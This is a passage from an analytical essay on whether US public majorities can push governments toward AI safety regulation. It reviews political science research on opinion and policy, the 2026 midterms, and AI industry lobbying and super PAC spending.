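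Enns warns against reading those two numbers as proof of equal influence. He also simulated worlds in which only one of the groups had any influence, and the corrected methods still gave positive estimates for both. The groups' preferences are so alike that nobody can tell from these data whose wishes the government followed.

Enns therefore went back to looking at the public as a whole. When the model includes interest groups, public opinion is strongly linked to policy, at least as strongly as business groups are. He takes this as evidence that public opinion and interest groups both matter. That is plausible, but the model doesn't include the affluent as a separate group, so some of the public's apparent influence could be theirs. The result weakens the claim that average citizens have no influence, but it doesn't show how much they have.

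The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed, since proposals are still more likely to pass when support is higher among the affluent. Enns doubts that this benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. The 83% of the affluent who did not support the cut would hardly have welcomed a better chance of it passing. This seems a good reply for unpopular proposals but a weaker one for popular ones, because a better chance of passing does help most of the affluent get what they want.

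All of these analyses leave out the people with the most money at stake in AI, so they can't show whether billionaires have unusual power over AI policy. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,400 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page treated this group as a rough stand-in for the truly wealthy. They cited a survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners, a sample of just 76 people, correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Enns compared a survey of multimillionaires around Chicago with polls of the general public and found a correlation of 0.67 across 66 questions. He shows that, given this figure, the affluent cannot resemble the very rich more closely than they resemble the median American.

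### Research that finds governments following opinion

Older studies found a stronger link between public opinion and American policy. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) found that when public opinion changed, policy moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) found that when the public became more liberal or conservative overall, policy from Congress, the president and the courts later moved the same way. Gilens and Page do not dispute these patterns, but they object that none of this work accounted for what the affluent and interest groups wanted, so the link between opinion and policy could be largely coincidental.

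Two thirds is also less impressive than it sounds, because policy that moved at random would go the public's way half the time. And these studies measure whether policy moves in the same direction as public opinion (responsiveness), not whether it matches what the majority wants (congruence), so a government could do well in them while its policy stayed far from the majority's position.

Soroka and Wlezien have developed the most detailed account of how opinion and policy adjust to each other, the thermostatic model. It starts from the observation that people rarely have an exact level of policy in mind, but they can say whether they want more or less than they have now. In symbols:

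R = P* − P

In the model, P* is the level of policy the public wants, P is the present level, and R, the demand for more, is the gap between them. Governments raise P when R is high, and R falls as P rises, much as a heating system switches off once a room is warm enough. Suppose voters want AI regulation at 60 and the law is at 20, so R is 40. If Congress moves the law to 35, R drops to 25, even though voters still want 60.

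Navigator's question about whether people want more regulation of AI measures something like R. The six-point rise between December 2025 and October 2026 is what the model would predict if people had grown more worried while the law did not change. The model also predicts that a modest law would lower the number. A politician could misread that fall as a loss of interest, and a campaign could lose support before it was halfway to its goal.

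Voters who do not know that a law has passed cannot adjust their demands to it, and politicians have less reason to respond to voters who are not paying attention. This may be one reason why earlier research, as Branham and colleagues note, found that responsiveness varies a great deal between policy areas. The public regularly hears about defence spending but, at least so far, not about the testing requirements for a new AI model.

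The choice of issues affects all of these results. Pollsters mostly ask about things already in the news, so Gilens's dataset leans toward prominent issues, and he and Page think the public is unlikely to have more influence over technical or obscure ones. The data also omit issues that are never polled. One commenter on Gelman's post suggested that ideas reach the agenda only if some faction of the very rich supports them. If so, the data would omit the cases in which ordinary people lose most completely and would overstate how much the rich and everyone else agree. Enns accepted in 2015 that Gilens's data could not rule out a version of this.

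Even a perfect sample of issues would not show whether public opinion caused the policy, especially since politicians might have persuaded the public first. Experiments on individual politicians can test this better than any of the studies above, but they cover single decisions instead of national policy.

### What 43% means for AI

The 43% rate is a reasonable starting estimate for a specific federal measure with about 80% support, such as the independent safety standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured. The estimate would start between 30% and 43% for mandatory testing before release, which had 71% support in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and for required government review, which had 65%. These comparisons are approximate because pollsters often ask people to choose between two AI policies, whereas Gilens used questions about whether people favoured or opposed a single policy.

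Gilens recorded whether each particular proposal was adopted, so the figure is not the probability that the United States will regulate AI at all. Congress could reject one testing bill and pass another. The figure also leaves out partial measures, because Gilens excluded 84 proposals that the government had adopted in part. A watered-down AI law could easily be such a case.

The four-year limit matters too, because a majority that fails within four years may still win later. If a proposal had an independent 43% chance in each of two four-year periods, its chance over eight years would be about 68%. The real figure is probably lower, because whatever blocked a proposal the first time often remains. Waiting is a serious problem with AI, since a law that arrives eight years late may regulate systems that no longer resemble the ones people were worried about.

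United business opposition to an AI policy would lower the estimate considerably, judging by the drop to 16% when five powerful groups were opposed and none were in favour. Support from even a few large industries would raise it. The 43% already describes fairly prominent issues, so for that figure to apply, the public would also need to care about AI policy more than it cares about most things pollsters ask about. The data end in 2002, so the estimate doesn't reflect any change since then in how Congress works.

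The 19-point gap between 24% and 43% is better evidence of whether voters can compel a government than the 43% itself. The two figures come from different proposals, and some of the gap must reflect lobbies and politicians who wanted the same things as the public. If public opinion caused all of it, an 80% majority would change the outcome of about one proposal in five. That would be a substantial effect, given that these people mostly do nothing beyond answering a pollster's question. The studies provide much less evidence about what happens when such a majority organises and votes on the issue, because Gilens measured how many people favoured each proposal and not how much they cared.

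## When do elected leaders follow the majority?

Elected leaders have the strongest reason to follow a majority when ignoring it could cost them their jobs. Research on elections and legislatures suggests five conditions for this:

- Enough voters care about the issue to change their votes over it.
- Voters can tell who is responsible for the policy.
- An election is near, and close enough for those votes to decide it.
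- Leaders know what voters think.
- The demand names a definite policy, so that voters can tell whether they got it.

Leaders sometimes act out of conviction or caution without all five conditions, but each missing condition makes it safer for them to do nothing. AI risk met some of the conditions in 2026. It fell furthest short on the number of votes at stake, because very few Americans chose a candidate based on AI issues.

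### How many votes is a majority worth?

A candidate who sides with the majority on an issue can win fewer votes on it than an opponent who sides with the minority, if the minority is much more likely to vote on that issue. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 80% favour AI rules and 20% oppose them. One candidate backs the rules and the other opposes them. Most people vote for their usual party regardless of the candidates' positions on AI, but 2% of supporters and 10% of opponents vote for whoever agrees with them on it. The candidate who backs the rules gets 4,800 of these votes (2% of 240,000), which is 1,200 fewer than the 6,000 (10% of 60,000) that go to the candidate who opposes them.

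| Supporters who vote on the issue | Opponents who vote on the issue | Votes gained by backing rules | Votes gained by opposing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 10% | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 8% | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 12,000 | 6,000 |

The two sides tie when mp = (1 − m)q, where m is the majority's share of voters, p is the share of the majority who vote on the issue, and q is the share of the minority who do. An 80% majority wins if p is more than a quarter of q, while a two-thirds majority needs p to be more than half of q. A bigger majority helps because it can win with a smaller share of its members voting on the issue.

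Converting opponents is an inefficient way to win, though. If a campaign starts with 2% of supporters and 10% of opponents voting on the issue, it could match the opponents' votes by getting another 1,200 supporters to vote on it. It would have to convert 10,000 opponents to do the same, if the converts were only as likely as the average supporter to vote on it.

Even a clear advantage on the issue may not decide an election. In the last row of the table, the candidate who backs the rules comes out 6,000 votes ahead, which is 2% of the district. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, they change the result only where the race was already within two points. A member who usually wins by twenty points can ignore them. Both candidates can also ignore them if they take the same position, because then nobody has a reason to switch. The calculation also leaves out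 campaign money, which can sway voters who have no view on AI.

### Blame and timing

Voters who are willing to switch also need to know whom to punish. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can trace a policy's effects to a member of Congress only if they notice them, connect them to a government action, and can see what the member contributed. Inaction on AI mostly doesn't meet these conditions. People cannot feel a risk that has not yet harmed them, and a bill that never reaches a vote leaves no record of who opposed it. A legislator under pressure from both voters and AI companies is therefore safer keeping a testing bill from reaching a vote than voting against it.

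Arnold also thought that legislators worry about opinions voters might form later. After a serious AI accident, people who had never thought about laws requiring AI testing might want to know who had blocked one. This gives a cautious legislator some reason to act even while few voters care. The reason is weak if an accident seems likely to happen only after the legislator retires.

Sharing power makes blame harder to assign. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in 19 democracies. They found that voters punished governments for a bad economy more reliably where one party clearly controlled policy than where coalition partners or an opposition-held second chamber shared control. Voters feel the economy more directly than AI policy, so governments can probably avoid blame for AI policy even more easily.

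The best evidence on timing concerns presidents. *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (2004), by Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts, compares the spending changes that presidents proposed in their budgets with the changes the public wanted. Presidents followed opinion more closely on issues familiar from daily life. As an election approached in the second half of a term, presidents with middling approval ratings followed opinion most. This makes sense because a very popular president can disappoint people on one issue and still win, while a very unpopular one gains too little by giving way. If the pattern holds for AI, a president is most likely to respond to voters when the next election is near and in doubt, and when voters deal with AI every day. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, but hardly any have dealt with a safety test for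 a frontier model.

### Do leaders know what voters think?

Legislators who want to follow their district's opinion can still misjudge it. Butler and Nickerson ran an experiment in New Mexico to test whether better information changes votes (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the spending proposals that the governor had called a special session to consider in the summer of 2008, and sent district-by-district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Legislators who received their district's results were much more likely to vote in line with them than those who did not.

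Because the recipients of the results were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that opinion itself changed votes, which the national studies by Gilens and others could not establish. The experiment may not have changed any law, though. Vote Smart (2008), which keeps records of legislative votes, shows that the session's tax rebate bill passed the House by 51 to 16, so 18 members would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

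Legislators talk to each other, so the information might also have reached members who never got a letter. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment to account for this and estimated that its total effect was about twice what Butler and Nickerson had reported. But a coding error had made all legislators look equally close in ideology. After correcting it in 2016, Coppock concluded that there was too little evidence to say that second-hand information had changed anyone's behaviour. The correction does not overturn the direct effect on members who received the results.

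The effect would probably be smaller in Congress. New Mexico's legislators are unpaid and have few staff, while members of Congress can commission their own polls. The New Mexico survey also covered specific proposals shortly before a vote on them. A poll showing that a district is worried about AI would give its representative much less to act on.

Politicians often misjudge voters' opinions, and the errors can be large. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) used surveys of 3,765 state legislative politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error, according to the paper's 2017 version. In earlier results described by Good Authority, a political science site, conservative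 politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points and liberal politicians by several. A follow-up survey suggested that campaigns and elections had not reduced these errors.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that the people who contact politicians were part of the cause, since Republicans had been especially likely to get in touch. Politicians may also assume that other people agree with them. Research described in a Niskanen Center interview found this "false consensus effect" to be large and persistent among political elites, but found less support for a general conservative bias. If contact is the problem, supporters of AI rules can help by phoning their representatives. But if politicians are projecting their own views, those who dislike regulation may keep thinking that voters dislike it too.

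### Policies or words?

Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that leaders can also use their knowledge of what voters want to avoid doing it. Shapiro's earlier work with Page had found that policy usually followed changes in opinion, but he and Jacobs thought the link had since weakened. In their account, leaders choose a policy that suits their own beliefs and their party's activists. Their pollsters then look for phrases that will make it sound like what the public already wants. Jacobs and Shapiro called this "crafted talk". Their main example was the 1993–94 fight over President Clinton's health plan, in which both sides used it.

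The outcome of that fight is one reason to doubt that leaders can easily win public support by changing their wording instead of their policy. The White House tested its language carefully, but the plan still lost public support and Congress never passed it. Jacobs and Shapiro could answer that the plan's opponents used more persuasive language. It is harder for them to explain Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson's finding that policy kept following the public's overall mood, which would be unlikely if leaders mostly ignored it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Jacobs and Shapiro accept that leaders become more responsive as a presidential election approaches.

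Canes-Wrone found in *Who Leads Whom?* (2006) that presidents tend to make public appeals about policies that people already like, and that these appeals help get such policies through Congress. On this view, presidents use public opinion more often than they create it. A president who wanted an AI testing law could therefore use the polls to push Congress, but a president who didn't want one could avoid the subject.

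Politicians can nevertheless move opinion, at least on a small scale. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, by Broockman and Butler, reports two experiments in which state legislators sent constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. Some constituents received a letter in which their legislator disagreed with them about an issue. The letters moved people towards the legislator's view, and people did not think worse of legislators for taking a position the constituents had opposed. The effect would presumably be weaker in an election campaign, when a rival can argue the other side.

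The wording of the public's demand therefore matters. A government can meet a demand to "take AI seriously" with a speech. If voters demand that developers pass an independent test before releasing a model, they can check whether the law requires one, so a speech is much less likely to satisfy them.

### Did AI move votes in 2026?

AI rose quickly as a priority for Americans in 2026. Navigator Research repeatedly asked them to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. AI gained four points in the eight months before the September warnings about rogue agents and ten in the next two. No other issue grew as much over the year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare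 (41%).

The warnings are a plausible cause. Ortutay and Sanders reported that even leaders of companies building frontier AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and industries rarely alarm their own customers. But AI was also becoming a campaign issue because of data centres, and Navigator's question does not distinguish fear of losing control of AI from anger about electricity bills.

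Choosing five issues is also a lenient test. AI came last of 13 issues that voters cared about in a September survey of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom the AI industry had made a top target, sponsored the survey. He had reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

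AI had little direct effect on how people voted in the midterm elections on 3 November. When Cygnal, a polling firm that works for Republicans, asked voters afterwards what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1%. The firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a webinar reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

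In the imaginary district of 300,000, Cygnal's 1% would be 3,000 people. If all of them wanted AI rules and voted for the party that backed them, instead of splitting evenly between the parties, the margin would shift by one percentage point. That would worry a member in a very close race, but almost nobody else. The actual shift would presumably be smaller, because some of the 3,000 would oppose the rules and others would have voted for the same party anyway.

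The 1% may understate how much voters cared about AI. People can vote on an issue only if the candidates differ on it, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. An issue can also add to a general dislike of the party in power without being anyone's main reason for their vote. The same voters told Cygnal that Democrats should crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. A new majority could reasonably take this as permission to regulate AI, but it would have little reason to fear losing votes if it didn't.

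Journalists disagreed about how much data centres affected the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger about them had helped the Democrats win control of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, a CBS News (2026) exit poll found that voters who opposed building them locally backed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. The poll can't show whether that opposition decided their votes, because Brown also led heavily among younger voters, independents and people unhappy with the economy, many of whom may have disliked data centres too. Even if Chow is right, a vote against a data centre is weak evidence of whether the voter wants tests for dangerous AI models.

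Priorities can still change quickly. AI's share in Navigator's surveys nearly doubled between August and October, and another scare could have a similar effect. In the May Fox News poll, Balara reported, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Older Americans also vote at higher rates, so politicians have reason to give them more attention than their numbers suggest. But 40% of all voters in that poll chose "extremely urgent", and six months later AI drove the votes of 1%, so calling an issue urgent is a poor guide to who will vote on it.

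### Whom to blame, and for what?

In 2026 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so voters who wanted federal action knew whom to blame, but they had difficulty finding a party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders described, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, although some of them must have disapproved of his handling of every issue. Voters also divided responsibility widely. In the Fox News poll, 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for AI, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president from January 2027. Blame will then be even harder to assign, because each side can accuse the other of blocking a law.

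The timing was also poor. The September warnings came less than two months before the election, so candidates had time to change what they said, but Congress hardly had time to pass a major law. The next election for the whole House is in November 2028, and the Constitution bars Trump from running for president again. Members of Congress may feel less secure now that Democrats have won in states such as Kansas and South Carolina, where they had long seemed unlikely to win. But voters in those races cared most about the economy and democracy, so members may well conclude that they can put off acting on AI.

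By December, several pollsters with different politics had found majorities for regulation, so any leader who followed the news would have known national opinion. Members could still misjudge their own districts. An error of 20 points, like the one early surveys found among conservative state politicians, would make 65% support for required government review look like 45%, but 86% support for independent safety standards would still look like a majority, at 66%. Better information could also make leaders less willing to act, because a member with perfect polling would know that most voters wanted AI rules but hardly any would base their vote on them.

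AI risk had only partly met the condition that voters make a definite demand. Large majorities supported some of the specific measures that pollsters described, but voters were not asking candidates for any one measure. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, said at the webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. The experts speaking alongside him did not agree on a single demand either. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted liability rules and a dedicated agency to evaluate systems before release, while the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily suggested incident reporting and testing before release. Voters in the Fox News poll split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate regulation with other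 countries.

Opponents of data centres had a much simpler demand. In a Gallup survey, 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg survey's result was much the same among people with a preference. Everyone can see whether a data centre is built, and residents usually know which officials approved it. In November, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

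Mamo pointed out that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their internal polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position didn't guarantee re-election, but the five conditions would predict that governors from opposing parties would move the same way before an election.

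Supporters of AI safety rules could copy part of this by asking every candidate to support or oppose one named bill. Voters could then see who had blocked it, and leaders would find it harder to give a speech instead of acting. Asking candidates to take a position would not by itself make voters care more about AI than about food prices.

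## How far can lobbying and campaign money hold back a majority?

Lobbying and campaign money can hold back a majority for years on questions that few voters follow, such as who may audit an AI developer. They have much less effect once voters are paying attention. In the 2026 elections, political groups backed by the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress and got little in return. But money also affects legislatures in ways other than deciding elections, some of which may matter more.

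### What money buys

Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment they ran with a group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. A meeting lets a company raise objections to a bill before most voters know the bill exists, though it does not decide how a legislator votes.

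Companies can also do some of a legislator's work. Congressional staff each cover many subjects, and few could write a workable definition of a frontier model. A developer can supply the definition, an estimate of what testing would cost, and a list of faults in the other side's draft. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly give this help to legislators who already agree with them, to help them get more done. If so, AI companies need only a few allies on the relevant committees and don't have to change many minds in Congress.

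A threat to fund a legislator's opponent costs almost nothing if it succeeds. If the legislator drops an AI bill for fear of hostile advertising, that influence doesn't appear in spending records. Carrying out the threat once can make it more believable to other legislators. Newsday reported that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and then ran for Congress, warned that the industry's campaign against him would deter other lawmakers.

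Gifts to safe incumbents can be worthwhile for donors because those incumbents may be writing laws for decades. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* lists $108,887 in direct gifts from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, whom Republicans made Speaker of the House in 2023, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, who became the Democrats' leader there the same year. Neither was in danger of losing his seat. Whichever party wins the House, its leaders largely decide which bills come to a vote.

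Donors can also keep an issue out of a campaign. Before the March primary in Texas, an AI-funded group spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), though it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". It gave voters no reason to ask what he thought about AI rules, and he won the nomination. Gizmodo reported that Bores claimed Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He had an interest in saying so, and the leaders might have thought that voters cared more about prices.

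### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business wins most often on issues that few voters follow. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that governments of the left and right largely deferred to senior managers. Politicians could win few votes by mastering such a technical subject, so they relied on the managers' expertise, and journalists often did the same. Executive pay, by contrast, made voters angry, which gave politicians a reason to challenge business.

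Voters pay attention to where data centres are built and, increasingly, to whether AI should be regulated at all, but few follow the details of a safety law. Suppose Congress required independent audits but let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Most voters would never hear about that clause, although it could determine whether the audits found any problems. Culpepper's theory therefore predicts that companies will have more success weakening a popular AI law than openly opposing one.

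A company that fights too visibly over an issue most voters are ignoring can make them pay attention to it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to punish a politician over AI.

### Do the bigger spenders win?

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had recently been working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years (*Lobbying and Policy Change*, 2009). Policy did not change on about 60% of them. The side that spent more on lobbying or gave more to campaigns won only about half the time. Knowing which side was defending existing policy helped much more in predicting the winner than knowing which side had more money.

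The link between money and policy outcomes is weak partly because rich groups often face opposition from other rich groups or from popular ones. Congress also has time for only a few issues, so most proposals fail whoever is behind them. Baumgartner and colleagues pointed out that existing policy already reflects past contests. If wealthy groups won those, they may now need only to keep policy as it is, so money could have mattered a great deal earlier despite the weak link. Gilens and Page's finding that interest groups affect policy is compatible with the weak link too, since their index counted groups, not money.

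Status quo bias helps AI companies that oppose federal safety testing, but it hinders those that also want pre-emption (a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject), because Congress would have to pass it.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it lobbies on much besides AI.

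Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That total covers every client, including companies that only use AI. According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, which is more than one for every two members of Congress.

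Anthropic supports stronger safety rules, and it spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The industry's election spending is also divided over regulation.

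### Two networks of super PACs

Most of that spending went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The larger of the two main networks, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

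Reports differ on how much the network has raised. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at more than $75 million. The larger figure includes the affiliates' money and may include pledges, which donors can still withdraw.

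The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. The company barred the nonprofit from using its gifts on elections, according to Sledge, although news reports often describe Public First's campaign spending as Anthropic's money. Such a gift can still help in an election by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have to fund.

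The disagreement between the two networks is narrower than it appeared from the attack advertisements. Both accept some guardrails, including protections for children online, and they differ most over pre-emption, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

### The New York primary

The two sides fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively chose its next member of Congress. One candidate, state assemblyman Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. Leading the Future spent about $8 million trying to defeat him.

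Estimates of the spending on Bores's side range from $11 million to nearly $19 million. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives $11 million for Public First Action, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million for the Public First network, and Stan gives about $15 million. The highest figure combines three AI-focused groups (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). For Public First alone, $13 million seems the best estimate. Sledge found that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, and subtracting Leading the Future's $8 million leaves about $13 million.

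One advertisement against Bores said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, according to Fortune (2026). The advertisements against him did not attack him for regulating AI. Avoiding that subject was sensible because most voters want AI regulated, but it also shows that his opponents had little confidence in their own case. Advertisements on his side told voters who was paying for the attacks. During one televised debate, three of the five commercials in one break were about him.

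Bores lost on 23 June, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% after 85% of the vote was counted, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). But Lasher, another state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. He promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Even if the $8 million Leading the Future spent caused Bores's defeat, the winner also supports AI safety law.

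It may not have achieved even that. Lasher had the backing of the governor and the retiring member, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg funded $10 million of spending to support him. Rogelberg (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026) wrote that Lasher was the favourite anyway. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had raised his support. That is plausible, but the millions spent supporting Bores must have helped him too, and nobody can separate the two effects.

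The attack could still have worked as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future showed that it would attack someone who led a push for regulation, and Public First showed that it would defend him. Pressure failed to deter at least one politician, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won a seat in the state senate. But election results don't show whether other politicians decided against writing such bills.

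### The retreat to safe seats

After New York, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future can't have held back for lack of money, since by 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to The Intercept's analysis, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Candidates could now use an opponent's endorsement from the industry against them.

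Donors still have some reason to spend on safe seats. Where one party nearly always wins, its primary effectively decides who holds the seat, and a modest sum can matter because the electorate is small. Earlier in the year, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to Republicans facing primaries in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News.

The network's main exception to this caution was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gave $4.5 million a few days before the election, and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nearly $4.1 million, including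 the primary runoff. They probably counted different committees, but by any of the three figures, this was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race.

### Adding up the money

AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of building a large fund, punishing critics and rewarding friends in both parties. Reports on the election often combined the two industries' money, but cryptocurrency groups spent about twice as much. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined total of $250 million, with about $170 million from cryptocurrency groups and $79 million from AI groups. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a much higher figure for AI because it counts what donors gave instead of what super PACs spent on candidates.

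| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on every side, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| Over $29 million | Spending by groups that favour the AI industry, up to late October | Rouhandeh |
| Over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors, up to September | Campaign Legal Center |
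| $170 million | Spending by cryptocurrency super PACs | White |

Some of the $180 million was still unspent after the election, and some went to groups that do not have to report how they spend it. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules. The $79 million is therefore a minimum for the industry's political spending. About a third of the $79 million, or $27 million, was spent on the fight over Bores.

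Combining AI and cryptocurrency spending can badly mislead. White reported that nearly three quarters of the two industries' money went to competitive races. This figure seems to contradict Sledge's 5% because it includes cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, nearly as much as AI super PACs spent on everything. That race also accounts for most of the $74.7 million that the two industries lost in the first twelve competitive races to be called. AI donors lost far less, mainly because they had risked less money.

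### Did the industry lose?

After the election, two campaigners argued in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article for In These Times, that voters had rejected the industry's money. They pointed out that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir, a data analysis company with a large AI business, lost their seats. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

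The national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation for many of these defeats. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI rules, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better. One of them, Rhett Marques, received $960,000 of help in his Alabama primary and then lost in a district that the state had redrawn to favour Republicans. Montana's 1st District, which Leading the Future had treated as reliably Republican, was still too close to call the next day.

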